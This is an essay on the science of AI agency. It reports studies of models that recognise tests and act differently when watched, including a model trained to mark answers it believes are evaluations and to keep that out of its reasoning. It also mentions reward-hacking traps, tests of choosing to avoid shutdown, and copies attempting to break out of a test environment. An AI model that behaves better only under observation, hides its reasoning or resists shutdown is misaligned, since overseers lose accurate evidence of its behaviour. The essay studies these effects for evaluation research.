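Economists can't rerun the 1970s with a different central bank, but some biologists can restart evolution from an earlier point. In 1988, Richard Lenski started 12 populations of bacteria from a single ancestor, and his team has frozen samples every 500 generations. When one population began to feed on citrate after about 31,500 generations, the team thawed earlier samples and found that the ability evolved again, but only rarely.

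A developer has more freedom than Lenski. She can save a model at any point in training, or change one thing in the training data and train the model again. She can also put the same question to a thousand copies, each starting with no memory of the others. People who fill in a questionnaire twice, by contrast, remember the first time, which can affect their answers.

Being able to retrain a model under changed conditions strengthens the demand that theories make predictions. An economist who explains a financial crisis may never get a second case to test her explanation on, and it would be unfair to dismiss the explanation for that reason. But someone who claims that an early stage of training gave a model its goals can test the claim by training a copy without that stage, at least when the model is small enough that developers can afford to retrain it.

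### Training without a design

An engineer who designs a clock decides what each wheel is for, so we can predict the clock's behavior from its design. Developers choose a network's structure, its training data and what to reward, but nobody decides what each weight is for.

Breeding is a closer comparison. In 1959, the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding foxes for tameness alone. His team reported that some of the foxes' descendants also had floppy ears and curly tails, although later researchers have questioned whether the breeding caused this. The model that researchers trained to write insecure code is a clearer example of training producing an unintended trait, because it also became malicious in ordinary conversations.

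We therefore can't learn what developers made from a description of what they wanted. A theory would be more useful if it predicted which other traits will come with the one that training rewards, and this too raises the standard for prediction.

### Findings that expire

Findings about AI can go out of date even faster than findings about the flu virus. Public health experts choose the strains for each winter's flu vaccine more than six months ahead, and by winter the virus may have changed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a finding about AI that went out of date in four days. peralice had reported that models often keep cheating even when it is obvious that they are being tested, and then a new model from Anthropic behaved differently.

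The evidence came from a trap in which a model could cheat by taking a shortcut. Fable 5.1 cheated in 57% of runs, and in 53% when a line at the top of the prompt described the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line reduced Fable 5.2's rate from 34% to 7%. The result is tentative because it is based on a single trap and a couple of days' work.

Tests can also become outdated as models change. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI has warned that an environment realistic enough for one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

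Training a new model resembles the policy changes in the Lucas critique, so a theory fitted to present models will soon be useless unless it also covers how behaviour depends on training. Theorists should therefore try to use old models to predict how new ones will behave. A forecast about the next model can be tested within months, so they can check their predictions often.

### Which thing is the agent?

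When bees move to a new nest, we can treat either the colony or each bee as the agent that chooses. Economists can similarly model a firm as one agent or model its owners and managers separately. In both cases, we can at least identify the individual bees or people. But with a language model, the agent might be the weights, a persona that the weights produce, the model together with its tools and stored notes, or a group of copies working on one task.

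The meaning of a prediction such as "the agent will resist replacement" depends on what counts as the agent. Suppose a company installs new weights but keeps the old instructions, tools and notes. The company has replaced the agent if the agent was the weights, but an agent defined as the persona may remain if the new weights can produce the same persona.

The distinction matters for ordinary predictions. On a set of harmful requests, the model that Donnelly and colleagues trained never used the section sign when it had no special instructions. When it was told in its instructions that it belonged to a certain family of models and that the conversation was an evaluation, it used the sign in 94.3% of its answers. The weights were the same both times, so anyone who predicted "the model's" behaviour from the weights alone would have been badly wrong in at least one case.

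The number of agents matters as well. Suppose tests show that a single copy of a model has a 0.1% chance of trying to break out of its test environment, and a company runs 1,000 copies. If they act independently, the chance that at least one tries is

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%.$$

If all the copies respond to the same rare cue, either every copy tries or none does. The chance of any attempt is then only 0.1%, but the company would face 1,000 attempts at once. Tests on single copies can't distinguish these possibilities.

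Conceptual work matters more when it is unclear what the agent is, because a forecast has to specify what it is about. Researchers can still learn from experiments that change the persona, the tools, the weights or the communication between copies one at a time, to see which change affects the behaviour most. The answer may vary by behaviour. For example, a preference for short answers might depend on the weights, while persistence on a long task might depend on the notes.

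### Models that recognise tests

The forum post *where we are on evaluation awareness* compares a model's recognition that it is being tested to an observer effect, such as a cold thermometer slightly cooling the water it measures. The comparison is limited because the water responds to the thermometer's temperature regardless of what the physicist is trying to find out.

Participants in psychology experiments are a better comparison. In 1962, Martin Orne argued that participants try to guess what the experimenter is looking for, and that their guesses affect what they do. Some machines also behave differently when tested. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted fitting diesel cars with software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. Engineers wrote that software for the purpose, whereas language models can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming them to.

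In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can recognise tests. They collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from ordinary use, and asked the models which were tests. Their score is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen record of ordinary use, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each proprietary family did best. The scores don't measure how often a model considers the possibility of a test unprompted, or whether it then acts differently.

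A model's unprompted remarks are a poor guide to what it has recognised. Donnelly and colleagues cite a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. When the institute asked after each interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned a test without prompting only 2.3% of the time, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Someone who relied only on unprompted remarks would have concluded that Opus 4.6 was worse at recognising tests.

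*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a similar gap in six open models. In each model, a pattern of activity separated test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no hint that it had recognised a test, and the strength of the pattern on a given prompt hardly predicted whether the model would mention one. This is compatible with the failure of Donnelly and colleagues' methods, since separating two collections of prompts is easier than telling whether a model has recognised a particular prompt as a test.

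A model's recognition that it is being tested is a problem for evaluators only if it changes the model's behaviour, and the evidence on this is mixed. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, describes an experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. But Donnelly and colleagues cite work on open reasoning models in which adding or removing remarks about tests had at most small effects on the answers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also reports that recognition and behaviour are only weakly connected in open models.

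The size of the effect seems to depend on both the model and the subject. In *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*, Fadelli describes a study in which ten models faced everyday dilemmas where following a rule meant setting aside a value such as sympathy. On average, a model's rate of following the rule differed by 5 to 50 percentage points depending on whether a cue suggested that someone might monitor its answers. About a quarter of the variation in these gaps was associated with particular pairings of model and value. But the researchers had worded the rules differently for each value, so they couldn't fully separate the effect of the value from that of the wording.

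Recognising a test does not always improve a model's behaviour. Infobae describes a study by the OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who tested whether six models respected warnings and compared the results with similar situations in real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Every model did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 points. In some attempts, the model reasoned about what the test was for. It succeeded 61.3% of the time when it correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when it thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions, presumably because it mistook the warning for one. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match the test to real cases only roughly.

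*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found a similar pattern in Qwen3-32B, which complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its capabilities than when it described a test of safety. Orne would have expected this, since his participants also responded to what they thought the experiment was about.

A simple calculation shows how recognition can mislead evaluators. Suppose a model misbehaves 2% of the time when it thinks it is in a test and 20% of the time otherwise, and it recognises 80% of tests. Evaluators will then observe misbehaviour in

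$$0.8\times2\%+0.2\times20\%=5.6\%$$

of their tests. If the next version recognises 95% of tests and is otherwise the same, they will observe 2.9%. It would be natural to conclude that the model had become safer, although its behaviour outside tests hadn't changed.

A theory can therefore predict every test result and still fail in ordinary use. To apply test results elsewhere, we have to assume something about what the model takes its situation to be, which a purely behavioural theory tries to avoid. Evaluators already face this problem. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned tests so often that the results would have been unreliable.

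### Theories that change their objects

The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "looping effects" for cases in which people change because of how others classify them, so that the classification has to change too. This doesn't happen with quarks, which behave the same way whatever physicists call them. One of Hacking's examples was multiple personality. When American psychiatrists began to diagnose it more often around 1970, a typical patient had two or three personalities. Within a decade the average was 17, and psychiatrists had added this to their description of the condition.

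One of the critics who denied in 2026 that agency is a natural kind draws a similar contrast between AI systems and uranium. In the critic's account, the physicist Leo Szilard told workers on the Manhattan Project to treat enriched uranium like a mule that was trying to kick them. The description was false, but it encouraged them to be careful and did no harm, because it had no effect on the uranium. If researchers describe AI systems as relentless pursuers of goals, however, the description may end up in training data or influence how developers train, and so help to produce such systems.

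In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of training text by comparing four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). They trained one model on ordinary web text. For another, they removed most text about AI systems and about sinister non-human characters such as HAL 9000, which made up about 9% of the original. They trained the other two on ordinary text with about 1% artificial documents added. One model's artificial documents showed AI systems behaving badly in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed them behaving well.

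The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions. Each described a situation and offered two actions, one of which, such as avoiding shutdown, was misaligned but useful for many different goals. Instrumental convergence predicts that agents will tend to choose such actions. The artificial documents covered situations like those in 2,671 questions. The other 1,503 had no matching documents, so they are a better test of whether the effect extends to situations the documents didn't cover.

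| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, even on situations the documents didn't cover, while the bad examples had a small effect that didn't extend to those situations. Random choice would score 50%, so even the model trained on bad examples had no clear overall preference for misaligned actions.

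After the models were trained further as assistants and told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The model trained on bad examples also chose it less often than the ordinary model did. Marks and colleagues cite the experiment as support for the persona theory, but it supports the claim about benign descriptions much better than the claim about malign ones.

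The results also call for caution because the models were small, each condition had only one training run, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting in the world. The filter removed news and fiction along with theory, so the results don't show how much theories of agency contributed. But they give theorists little reason to stop writing about dangerous AI. Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI, and many of the good examples described an AI that considered a misaligned action and rejected it.

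Donnelly and colleagues provide a more direct case of text about AI changing an AI. They generated 164,470 documents about a fictional company whose models use the section sign whenever they think they are being evaluated. After they trained their own model on these documents, it began to do the same. They needed further training only to stop the model from discussing this behavior in its reasoning.

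Researchers can study looping effects in AI by experiment, at least for models small enough to train several times. Tice and colleagues were able to do the equivalent of raising a group of patients who had never heard of multiple personality, which Hacking could not do.

Theories can also change AI systems through the people who build them. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found that option prices moved closer to a well-known pricing formula after traders began to use it, and further away after the crash of 1987. A developer who believes that capable agents have a single goal might likewise train a system on a single score and penalise indecision. If the system then behaved as though it had one goal, this would be weak evidence for the theory. A system whose training didn't assume the theory would provide better evidence.

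One objection is that safety researchers have little influence over any of this. Companies will pay for AI that can run a business or trade shares without help, so somebody will build systems that pursue goals, whatever theorists write. The critic who drew the contrast with uranium accepts that this pressure exists but doubts that it is the only influence, because companies also depend on reputation and cooperation among their staff. Commercial pressure makes it likely that some systems will persist at long tasks, but it doesn't determine whether their preferences are complete or whether their goals belong to a persona.

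Theories can change AI systems, so a theorist has to be careful about her assumptions even before anyone tests them, since a false assumption may influence what developers build. She must also consider how publishing a prediction could affect whether it comes true. If she announces that models will cheat on a certain test, developers may fix the problem, and her prediction will fail even though it was right about the models she studied.

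| Difference | Comparison | What it strengthens |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can read the weights | A roundworm's mapped neurons | Conceptual work on what would count as a goal |
| Developers can copy, rerun and retrain systems | Lenski's frozen bacteria | Prediction, because theorists can ask for new cases |
| Nobody designs the systems part by part | Foxes bred for tameness | Prediction of traits that nobody asked for |
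| New models replace old ones within months | Flu strains | Prediction of new models from old ones |
| The agent may be the weights, a persona, a model with tools, or a group of copies | Bee colonies and firms | Conceptual work on what a forecast is about |
| Models may recognise a test and act differently | People in psychology experiments | Conceptual work on what a model takes its situation to be |
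| Theories can change the systems they describe | Psychiatric diagnoses and option prices | Both, because assumptions and published forecasts have effects |

### Maps and blueprints

Herbert Simon, who worked in both economics and AI, called fields such as engineering and medicine "sciences of the artificial", since they study how things might be as well as how they are. Nora Ammann applies his idea to AI in *Towards a Philosophy of Science of the Artificial*. Natural scientists draw maps of what already exists, while designers draw blueprints. Our maps limit which blueprints we can draw, and what we build from the blueprints later appears on the maps.

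Ammann argues that a general-purpose AI could take several forms, just as trains can run on coal, electricity or magnetic levitation. Passengers seldom need to know which kind they are on. The differences matter in unusual conditions, as Simon illustrated with a bridge. In normal use, a bridge is a level surface for vehicles, and we learn about its materials only when somebody overloads it. The differences may matter a great deal for AI. Ammann suggests that a single large system might be harder to interpret, while a collection of cooperating systems might be more likely to collude.

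Ammann criticizes scientific realism, the view that scientific theories are approximately true descriptions of the world. She thinks a realist would treat the question of how to build general-purpose AI as a question about what such AI really is, whose answer researchers will eventually discover. This leaves no room for choice, although money and politics also affect which technologies mature. The ban on human cloning, for example, stopped people from improving the technique. She prefers a pragmatic realism, which accepts that the world exists independently of us but judges research partly by whether it helps people achieve their aims.

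A realist can rightly reply that a claim like "If developers build a system in this way, it will behave like that" can be true or false even if nobody ever builds the system. Designers depend on such claims, so they need accurate predictions at least as much as natural scientists do. But Ammann is right that these claims don't determine which system to build.

One proposal for making that choice is to compare design paradigms, which are ways of building a type of system and reasoning about how it will behave, such as automobile engineering. The proposal has three criteria.

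Adaptivity requires good reason to believe that the system will keep working across a range of conditions. A car should work in rain and after 10,000 kilometres, but it need not work under water. A powerful AI should also not modify itself into something that its developers' methods no longer cover. Economy requires that the system do its job at a cost proportionate to its uses. Control requires good reason to believe that the system will do what its operators set it to do.

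Two of these criteria are largely about prediction. Adaptivity concerns how a system behaves in new conditions, and control concerns how it responds to instructions. Economy is different because a system can be perfectly predictable and still too expensive to use.

The proposal's main example is Eric Drexler's idea of relying on many specialised AI services instead of one general agent. Some critics say the services would eventually merge into an agent or come under the control of one, which is an objection about adaptivity. Others say keeping the services safe would require safe agents to police them, which is an objection about control. Two more objections, both about economy, are that agents can do valuable things that no collection of services can, and that an integrated agent would perform better with the same resources.

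These objections are largely independent. The services might merge into an agent that is safe because developers had found services easier to control. They might also stay separate but still need a safe agent to guard them. A critic who proves that services would merge into an agent therefore still has to show that this agent would be harder to control than one built deliberately.
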